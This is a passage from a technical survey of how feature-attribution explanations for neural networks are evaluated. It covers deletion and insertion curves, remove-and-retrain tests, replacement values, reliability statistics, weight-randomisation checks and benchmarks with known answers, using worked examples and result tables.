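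This matters to an auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on gender. If two inputs both reveal the applicant's gender and either is enough to change the decision, a search for the smallest sufficient set will list only one. The lender could remove that input, and the model would keep making the same decisions using the other. Axiotis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their definition suits people who want a few features rather than equal scores for all redundant ones. An auditor should instead search for features to remove, or repeat the search after deleting the features already selected. Fong and colleagues also describe a combined objective that rewards a high score inside the mask and a low score outside it.

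### Judging a search by its own objective

Sarpong and Commey point out that all complete methods, which include Integrated Gradients, automatically pass a test of completeness. Greedy PIG, TRACE and Ra-NEM have a similar but smaller advantage on insertion scores, because they optimise those scores or something very close to them.

A search can improve the score on its chosen objective while worsening the score on another measure. TRACE scores each set of regions only by the network's output when those regions are kept. On a standard ResNet-101, starting greedy search from TRACE's sets improved the insertion score slightly, from 0.841 to 0.848, but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. On CLIP RN101, the deletion score worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

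Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM trains with three kinds of replacement and random numbers of pixels, so it is not tailored to one version of the test. They also report that it kept its lead over RISE and Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt whether the test used noise, zeros or blur. This is weak support because the training used the same three replacements. More convincingly, they found that a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses zeros and blur, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three. The ranking therefore carries over to replacements not used in training, at least on this network.

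The result of a search still holds for the change it found. If a mask covers 5% of an image and the network no longer predicts the class, one run of the network confirms it. But the mask doesn't predict what other changes would do, and Ra-NEM's scores don't estimate how much the output would fall. Møller and colleagues state that only the order of the scores is meaningful.

### When iteration repays its cost

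The user can quickly check whether a ranking needs recomputing by deleting the few features with the highest scores, taking a new gradient, and comparing the order of the remaining features with their original order. If the order has hardly changed, the original ranking is probably good enough. If a feature has moved from the bottom to the top, as x₂ does in the max example, more rounds of recomputing are worthwhile.

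The amount of computation per explanation varies widely:

| Method | Result | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Gradient | Ranking | One gradient per round |
| Greedy PIG | Ranking | 2,000 gradients |
| Deletion or preservation game | One mask | 300 gradients |
| Extremal perturbation | Smallest of six masks | 9,600 gradients |
| TRACE | Set of eight regions | About 160 runs |
| Greedy search over 64 regions | Ranking | About 4,100 runs |
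| Ra-NEM | Ranking | One run, after training |

For a single image, the deletion game requires computing about as many gradients as a careful use of Integrated Gradients, so it is a reasonable way to find a small region to remove. With a few dozen regions or words, TRACE or greedy search is better because it measures every candidate's effect exactly and doesn't need access to gradients. Greedy PIG suits people who need to rank many features and expect some to be redundant.

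Ra-NEM saves time only when there are many images to explain, because it has to be trained first. Training took 700 seconds for ResNet-50. By the times in the earlier table, Ra-NEM's total time, including training, drops below that of RISE after about 76 images, extremal masks after 210, and Integrated Gradients after 16,000. A new or retrained classifier needs a new Ra-NEM, so these image counts start from zero after each update.

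Someone who has already chosen the change doesn't need to iterate. Anyone who searches for one should round the final mask to zeros and ones before measuring its effect, because a half-blurred pixel is only partly removed, and the output may change when the mask is rounded.

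## Testing an attribution by removing and restoring features

One run of the network is enough to check a change found by a search, but a ranked list of features is harder to check because it has implications for many sets of features. The usual test removes features in ranked order and measures how quickly the output falls. The result depends partly on choices unrelated to the attribution, such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel. The result can also contradict a direct measurement of prediction error.

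### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace them with a baseline value in that order, a few at a time.
3. Run the network after each step and record the output.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.
5. Do the same with random orders and compare the areas.

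A small area means that the output fell early. The comparison with random orders matters because removing features in any order usually lowers the output eventually. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features with the highest scores first, so a large area is better.

For f = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ with every feature equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the output is 6. Gradient × input gives scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1. Integrated Gradients gives 1½, 1½, 2 and 1, because it splits the product term's contribution of 3 equally between x₁ and x₂. Recomputing gradient × input after each removal gives a third removal order. Once x₁ is zero, the slope for x₂ is also zero, so x₃ and x₄ are removed next.

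| Removal order | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 6, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients: x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 6, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Recomputed: x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Average over all orders | 6, 3.75, 2, 0.75, 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Each of these areas is the sum of the averages of neighbouring outputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) instead adds up the outputs after each removal, which would lower every deletion area here by 3 and leave the differences between them unchanged.

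Gradient × input has a worse deletion area than an average random order, because removing x₂ straight after x₁ has no further effect on the output. But it exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, while Integrated Gradients predicts only half the effect of deleting x₁ or x₂. Over the four single-feature deletions, the infidelity (the mean squared prediction error) is 0 for gradient × input and 1.125 for Integrated Gradients. Deletion area and infidelity therefore rank the two attributions in opposite orders. Deletion area measures how well an order works when removals accumulate, so infidelity is the better guide for someone who plans to delete only one feature.

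Deletion and insertion can also give conflicting results. The recomputed order has the smallest possible deletion area, but its insertion area is worse than the random average because it restores x₂ last, and x₁ has no effect without x₂. Integrated Gradients has the largest possible insertion area.

Each curve also covers only a few of the possible sets of features, here 5 of 16. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore treats a large insertion area as evidence about the particular sequence of images tested. A large area doesn't show that the attribution would predict the effect of removing a different set.

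### Rankings and sizes

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, introduced earlier, each correspond to a single point on these curves. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing the top k features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others. With k = 2, gradient × input selects x₁ and x₂. The output falls by 3 when these are removed, and also by 3 when only they are kept. Integrated Gradients selects x₃ and either x₁ or x₂. The output falls by 5 when these are removed and by 4 when only they are kept. Integrated Gradients therefore does better on comprehensiveness, and gradient × input does better on sufficiency.

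Multiplying every score by ten would not change the result of any of these tests, because they use only the order of the scores. To test the sizes, Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the fall in output when all n are set to the baseline. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, because it defines each feature's score as the fall in output when that feature alone is set to the baseline. When n is the total number of features, the property is completeness.

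In practice, few attributions satisfy the property for sizes in between, so Ancona and colleagues measure how close they come. They draw 100 random sets of each size and compute the correlation between the summed scores and the actual falls. The four-feature example is small enough to use every set:

| Features removed | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
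| 3 | −0.64 | 0.43 |

Gradient × input gets worse as the sets grow because it counts the product 3x₁x₂ twice whenever a set contains both x₁ and x₂. The correlation can also be misleading, because it can differ between two methods with the same mean squared error. For pairs, gradient × input predicts five of the six falls exactly and is wrong by 3 on the other, while Integrated Gradients is wrong by 1.5 on four of them. Both methods have a mean squared error of 1.5, but their correlations differ.

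Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. Occlusion had the highest correlations for small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, and Integrated Gradients did better on large ones. Likewise, when pixels were removed from one handwritten digit, occlusion's order changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, after which Integrated Gradients overtook it. On a nearly linear network for classifying film reviews, all the methods performed equally well.

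| Test | What it measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Ranking | Smaller area |
| Insertion curve | Ranking | Larger area |
| Comprehensiveness | Choice of the top k features | Larger fall |
| Sufficiency | Choice of the top k features | Smaller fall |
| Sensitivity-n, as defined | Sizes | Exact match |
| Sensitivity-n, as a correlation | Relative sizes | Higher correlation |
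| Infidelity | Sizes | Smaller error |

### The replacement value

Picard and colleagues tested 11 ways of replacing pixels on a ResNet-50, including random noise, a constant colour, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion area changed so much with the replacement used that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular attribution method. The ranking by insertion area was much more stable on this network, though slightly less stable on a vision transformer.

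Unfortunately, insertion is stable because it starts from an image with no original pixels, and so rewards whichever ranking makes the image resemble the training data soonest. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's activations with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

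Even for a linear function, the best ranking of features depends on what removal means. In the earlier investment example, if removal means selling a whole holding, the $100,000 holding should go first, as it does when ranked by gradient × input. If removal means withdrawing one dollar, the dollar should come from the $1,000 holding, which ranks first by the plain gradient.

Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear functions, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the best deletion order when removed features are set to zero. They also claim that the plain gradient is best when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, but this proof has a sign error. The noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so the output falls fastest if the features with the lowest slopes go first, the reverse of the order they give. The claim is correct if removal subtracts the noise. Whether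 the noise is added or subtracted, the best order depends only on the slopes, so the broader point that the replacement determines the best method still holds.

Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get one score. They use two kinds of replacement because the result is sensitive to such settings. Picard and colleagues computed the same difference for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and found that the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement.

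Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that a poor replacement value can make a test almost useless. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan in steps of 5%, filling them with black, white or the scan's darkest value. They also tried attention masking, which needs no replacement value because it stops the transformer from reading the patch. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients from every layer, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps more spatial detail.

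| Removal order | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, the six attribution methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly distinguishable from a random order. The black value lay outside the range of any test scan, and replacing even random patches with it quickly reduced the network's confidence. With attention masking, removing random patches reduced confidence much less, while the scores of the best two methods barely changed.

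Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that whether Grad-CAM or Gradient Attention Rollout ranks higher depends on what replaces the removed features. This is weak evidence, because the two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap. The gap between a random order and the best methods is much more convincing. Attention masking is probably the best option for a transformer that processes an image in patches, but other kinds of network have no equivalent.

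### Step size, output and class

Removing several features per step requires fewer runs but doesn't show how the output changes within each step. With steps of two features in the four-feature example, the order from Integrated Gradients and the recomputed order both give outputs of 6, 1 and 0, so their deletion areas no longer differ. The comparison also depends on which part of the curve is measured. In the MRI study with attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole curve, but their areas over the first 30% of removals were 0.117 and 0.110, respectively. The early part is more relevant to someone who will remove only a few features, although this difference is also within the margin of error.

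Researchers also have to choose whether the curve should track a logit or a probability. Suppose one ranking lowers a logit difference from 8 to 3, 3 and 0, and another lowers it from 8 to 6, 1 and 0. The first has the smaller area for the logit difference, 10 against 11. In a network with two classes, converting the outputs to probabilities gives areas of 2.65 and 2.48, so the second ranking now has the smaller area. This happens because softmax shrinks the difference between 6 and 3 much more than the difference between 3 and 1. The curve should use the same output as the attribution, or the effect of the softmax will count as an error in the attribution.

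The choice between the predicted and the true class matters only when the network is wrong. The MRI network's accuracy was 57%, so the two choices would produce curves for different classes on 43% of the test scans. A curve meant to explain a network's mistake has to be for the class the network predicted. Removing the features responsible for the mistake could make the true class more likely, which would worsen the attribution's score if the curve were for the true class.

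Some attribution methods, such as attention weights, give one map per scan regardless of the class. To compare them fairly with gradient methods, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative evidence did not cancel. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, while a map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead in the original comparison therefore came from computing its maps for a specific class.

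### Retraining after removal

The most common objection to these tests, also raised earlier in the argument for axioms, is that the output may fall only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. A deletion curve can't separate this effect from a real loss of evidence.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced an influential test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. The original procedure repeats the training five times for each combination of attribution method and proportion of pixels removed.

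*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not lower the retrained network's accuracy, while removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order did. Taken at face value, this means Integrated Gradients mostly selected pixels that didn't matter.

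But ROAR evaluates new networks, while the attribution is meant to explain the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the important features of a dataset. Suppose two features contain the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the second a score of zero. After the first is removed, the new network learns to use the second, so its accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR rates the correct attribution poorly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

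The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole that shows the new network where it was. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network only on masks recording which pixels were removed, without the images themselves. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. This leak keeps accuracy high after removal, making an attribution look worse than it is.

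ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from bird photographs without using any attribution, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy:

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
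| 90% | 62% | 5% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is by far the better attribution, although neither choice depends on the network being explained. Removing scattered pixels destroys little information, which may partly explain why Integrated Gradients, whose maps are grainy, did so badly on CIFAR-10.

Song and colleagues also blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This alone does not prove that the test is faulty, because a blurred map could still be a better guide to which regions to remove, just as averaging noisy measurements can improve an estimate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a fault because it contained no information about the network.

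### Less conspicuous replacements

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the removed pixels hard to spot and skips the retraining. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD finds the missing values together by solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly.

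To test ROAD, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. The second order leaves the same images as an insertion test. The two rankings were unrelated when one fixed colour replaced the removed pixels (rank correlation 0.01), but agreed more closely with ROAD (0.58). Retraining the network on ROAD's images produced similar rankings to not retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,900 seconds with ROAR.

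Agreement between two versions of a test does not prove that either is right, and all eight methods were variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. Blurring an attribution map also still tends to improve its ROAD result, as it did in 78 of 81 comparisons in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

A realistic replacement may also fail to remove the evidence. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises an animal by the snow behind it. Software that fills gaps with plausible content would replace the snow with more snow, so the test would show no effect even though the network relies most on the snow. Among the replacements they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They suggest generating a replacement image that brings the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better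 compromise between removing information and keeping images realistic, but the replacement differs between networks, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

### Controlling how many words remain

ROAD depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) considers it suitable only for images. For text, a different approach removes words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise its embedding is set to zero. The comprehensiveness version reverses the probabilities. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the effect of removing every word.

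In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test gives better results to attributions whose scores are high on average. For film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients kept 21 and 18. The random scores got a sufficiency result of 0.132, against 0.087 and 0.089 for the two gradient methods, only because the model received more of the review.

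Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. For example, with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test keeps 1.1 words on average. With α = ½, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the test keeps 1.6 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the curve. They use two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the table shows averages over five datasets. Value Zeroing removes the representation of one token at a time, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Higher is better in every row, including the sufficiency rows.

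| Model and test | Random | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Value Zeroing | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sufficiency | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| Llama, comprehensiveness | 0.779 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.766 | 0.919 |
| Mistral, sufficiency | 0.365 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0.454 |
| Mistral, comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.520 |

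Every method beat random scores on sufficiency, and the three gradient methods performed almost equally. On comprehensiveness, none of the three beat random scores for Mistral. For Llama, they beat random scores on average, mainly because of one dataset of yes-or-no questions where the results were several times larger than elsewhere. On both sets of film reviews, random scores did slightly better than all three.

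This result may understate how well Integrated Gradients performs, because Huang and Chan used only 16 steps to save memory. The language models described earlier needed 500 to 1,000 steps for the scores to add up correctly.

The correction makes comparisons fairer but leaves other problems. A sentence with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike ordinary text. On one of the film review datasets, most methods beat random scores only when the expected share was above about half. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need that much context or because the attributions rank the top words in the wrong order.

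### Recent comparisons

For images, smoothing the gradient usually improves its ranking. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods on 565 photographs and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, using the area under the curve as pixels are removed in ranked order. KernelSHAP measures the effect of hiding random sets of regions, and AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. Lower areas are better:

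| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | KernelSHAP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% of removals | 8.45 | 8.10 | 8.29 | 7.77 |
| First 20% of removals | 8.08 | 7.02 | 7.50 | 6.43 |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 | 6.71 | 0.10 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first 20% of removals do not overlap, so the order of the four methods is fairly secure for this network and this test. KernelSHAP came third even though it runs the network on altered images. It gives every pixel in a region the same score, which puts it at a disadvantage in a test that ranks individual pixels.

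The benefit of Integrated Gradients depends on the network. In the earlier results of Møller and colleagues, Integrated Gradients clearly beat the saliency map on ConvNeXt but not on ResNet-50.

Maps built from interventions, which measure the effect of hiding each region, do best when the test removes regions in a similar way. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of an image. They replaced the highest-scoring 20% of an object's pixels with an average value and measured how far the network's confidence in that object fell. Confidence fell most when they chose the pixels using an intervention map, but a gradient map was faster to compute and changed less when they slightly altered the image. In the insertion test, which restores pixels, a gradient map that spreads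 its scores widely came first. Because insertion favoured such broad maps, Sakib and colleagues advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

They also combined the gradient and intervention maps, giving extra weight to pixels that scored highly in both. The combined map beat the gradient map on the deletion test in all 17 runs, although many of those runs shared the same networks and images. It still caused a smaller fall than the intervention map alone, so its main advantage is greater stability. Like the intervention map, it is much slower than a gradient because it requires running the network separately for every region.

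## Checking whether the test itself can be trusted

In the earlier four-feature example, gradient × input scored better on infidelity and Integrated Gradients scored better on deletion area. A conflict like this may mean that one of the tests is faulty or that they measure different things, and more tests of the same kind won't show which.

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two measures rank-non-equivalent if they put two explanations of the same output in opposite orders even once. Two such measures may still agree on most inputs.

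Their example has four features, all equal to 1, and a zero baseline. The output is 20 with every feature present. Deleting x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Keeping only two features gives these outputs:

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 7 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 6 |

The next table compares three attributions. Infidelity covers the four single deletions, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features.

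| Attribution | Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first, and none of them contains a mistake. A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but it predicts that deleting x₃ and x₄ together will lower the output by 3, when the output falls by 19. C has the best comprehensiveness because it ranks those two features at the top. A is the better choice for predicting the effect of deleting one feature, and C is better for finding a damaging pair to delete.

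### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure by three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the network's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
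| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced by a baseline | Predicted fall paired with actual fall | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Fall in output | None, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only top features kept | Fall in output | None, as there is one comparison |
| Insertion area | Top features restored in growing sets | Output | Mean |

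Faithfulness correlation is the same calculation as the correlation version of Sensitivity-n. The description leaves out ROAR because of its retraining.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement comes from these choices, not from measurement error. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 could be used to predict the effects of four deletions, to rank the features, or to pick two of them. Each purpose calls for a different test, so the test has to match the intended one.

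Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, listing the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, using Shapley values to divide the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and naming the largest ones. The regulation's official interpretation requires accurate reasons, but not an explanation of how a factor counted against the applicant. It also allows different comparisons, for example with the average of all applicants or with those at or just above the passing score. The lender therefore needs a defensible ranking of factors more than the exact size of each contribution, and can largely choose the baseline. The notice might not tell an applicant whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

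*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Adding a tolerance is useful because it makes the user decide how large an error matters. The training condition is too strict for some purposes. If someone will actually cover part of a photograph with a grey square, a prediction of the network's response can be correct even if the network never saw grey squares in training. The condition matters more when the grey square is meant to represent missing evidence.

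### Reliability across images and measures

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability statistics from psychological testing. They treated each image as a judge that ranks several attribution methods, and asked whether the judges agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's α, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

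so 1 means that every image gives the same ranking and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

The study used one network, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all 10,000 test images. It compared the saliency map, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the layers. An edge detector, which ignores the network entirely, served as a reference. The table gives α for a deletion test of 100 pixels, highest scores first, and for the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of replacing that pixel alone:

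| Test and replacement | With the edge detector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Deletion, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Single-pixel correlation, average colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Single-pixel correlation, random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest α in the study was 0.48, and including the edge detector inflated it, because that test consistently ranked the edge detector low. A low α shows that a method's average rank is a poor guide to its performance on the next image. It doesn't prove that the individual measurements are wrong. With a fixed replacement colour, repeating the test on the same image gives the same result, and the best method may really differ between images.

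The removal order mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, where a slower fall in output is better, the ranking of methods reversed. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition ranked best and gradient × input last. Edge maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little information. Gradient × input and SHAP also give negative scores, which should mark pixels whose removal raises the output. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, both methods did better than removing pixels in random order.

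Correlations between measures were mostly weak. For each method, the falls in output under the two removal orders were positively correlated across images, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. A large fall is good in one order and bad in the other, so these positive correlations mean that a method tended to do badly by one test on the images where it did well by the other. Perhaps the output falls easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from a single network and recommend repeating the checks on any new model and dataset.

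More recent work finds better agreement, at least among similar measures. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on four document-reading models and eight datasets. Correlations were strong among deletion tests, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, and moderate for Sensitivity-n, at around 0.5 to 0.65. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also found that measures with similar mechanisms rank methods alike, and warns that choosing similar measures can bias a comparison. Several deletion tests that agree therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

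Infidelity had no correlation with the other measures in *DocXEval*, and Saifullah and colleagues call it unreliable. But they used a version that, as Yeh and colleagues define it, replaces the whole input with a noisy copy of the baseline. This tests little beyond whether the scores add up to the right total, so agreement with measures of ranking would be surprising. The result is a good reason to avoid this version, but it is little evidence about infidelity measured on the deletions a user will actually make.

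### Randomising the weights

A different check tests whether an attribution depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, starts from the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) and so changes with the weights, as it should. For a deep network, the check replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the new map with the original. The researcher can randomise all the layers at once, one after another from the output layer down, or only one layer. A companion check trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original ones.

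The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same after the network had lost what it had learned. Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients at each ReLU in the backward pass, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the two methods that failed had done well on other measures, so the check revealed a fault that those measures missed.

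The outcome also depends on the images and on how the maps are compared. For example, a linear function might have eight input features, with x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 and the other six equal to 0. If randomising the weights changes the slopes of x₁ and x₂ from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, gradient × input ranks those two features in the opposite order. The correlation between the two maps is still 0.5, because both give zero to the other six features. Those zeros are correct, since setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero. A high correlation after randomisation can therefore come from the input rather than from a fault in the attribution.

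*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a similar criticism using trained networks. Each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to recognise the digit and another the shape. A good map should highlight whichever object the network uses. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this check, so it gave no reason to prefer either. The paper still accepts that an attribution independent of the model is useless for explaining it.

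Researchers now mostly use randomisation to rule methods out. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) randomises a ResNet-18 from the top layer down and reports that the correlation with the original map falls as more layers are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does the same for a transformer and finds that the maps look more similar when measured by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed when all the weights were random, so the check could not help choose between them. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report at least one of the two checks, and describe both as necessary but not sufficient.

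Passing the randomisation check shows that an attribution depends on the weights. It doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of a large change, because the check never runs the network on a changed input. For example, if we reverse the sign of every gradient score, the maps before and after randomisation both change sign, so the correlation between them stays the same. The reversed gradient therefore passes whenever the original does, even though it predicts the opposite effect for every change.

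### Networks with known answers

Researchers can check an attribution if they know which features the network uses, and one way to know is to plant a shortcut. In Sarpong and Commey's protocol for text, researchers add a telltale word to the training examples of one class, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks the word near the top. The verification is essential because a network may learn to ignore a planted feature. For images, the planted feature can be a small patch, or trigger, like the white square in the earlier automobile pictures.

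Scoring maps by their average error can also rank a blank map above one that finds the trigger. Suppose a trigger covers 1% of an image, and the correct map is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. A map that gives 1 to the trigger and 0.02 to every other pixel identifies the trigger perfectly, but its average error is about 0.02. A blank map, which is 0 everywhere, has an average error of 0.01. Checking whether the highest scores fall on the trigger avoids this problem.

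*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) removes the uncertainty of training by setting the weights by hand. Each of its 14 graph neural networks detects one chemical motif, a small arrangement of atoms and bonds, in real molecules. In these networks, every atom has a list of numbers and receives messages from its neighbours. All 14 classified millions of molecules without a mistake. The correct attribution is the set of atoms in all copies of the motif.

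Matuszek and colleagues sum the absolute scores of each atom's features and measure how often a motif atom outranks another atom in the same molecule. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing or equal scores would give. They built each network with two different final steps. One finds the atom with the strongest evidence for the motif and outputs the strength of that evidence. The other limits the output to between 0 and 1:

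output = ReLU(1 − Πᵢ ReLU(1 − aᵢ)),

where aᵢ is the strength of the evidence at atom i and Π multiplies over all the atoms. The last column of the table comes from one additional network with a more conventional type of layer, which detects whether a molecule contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group (carbon with a double bond to oxygen).

| Method | Strongest evidence, 14 networks | Limited output, 14 networks | Conventional layer, one network |
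|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.649 |

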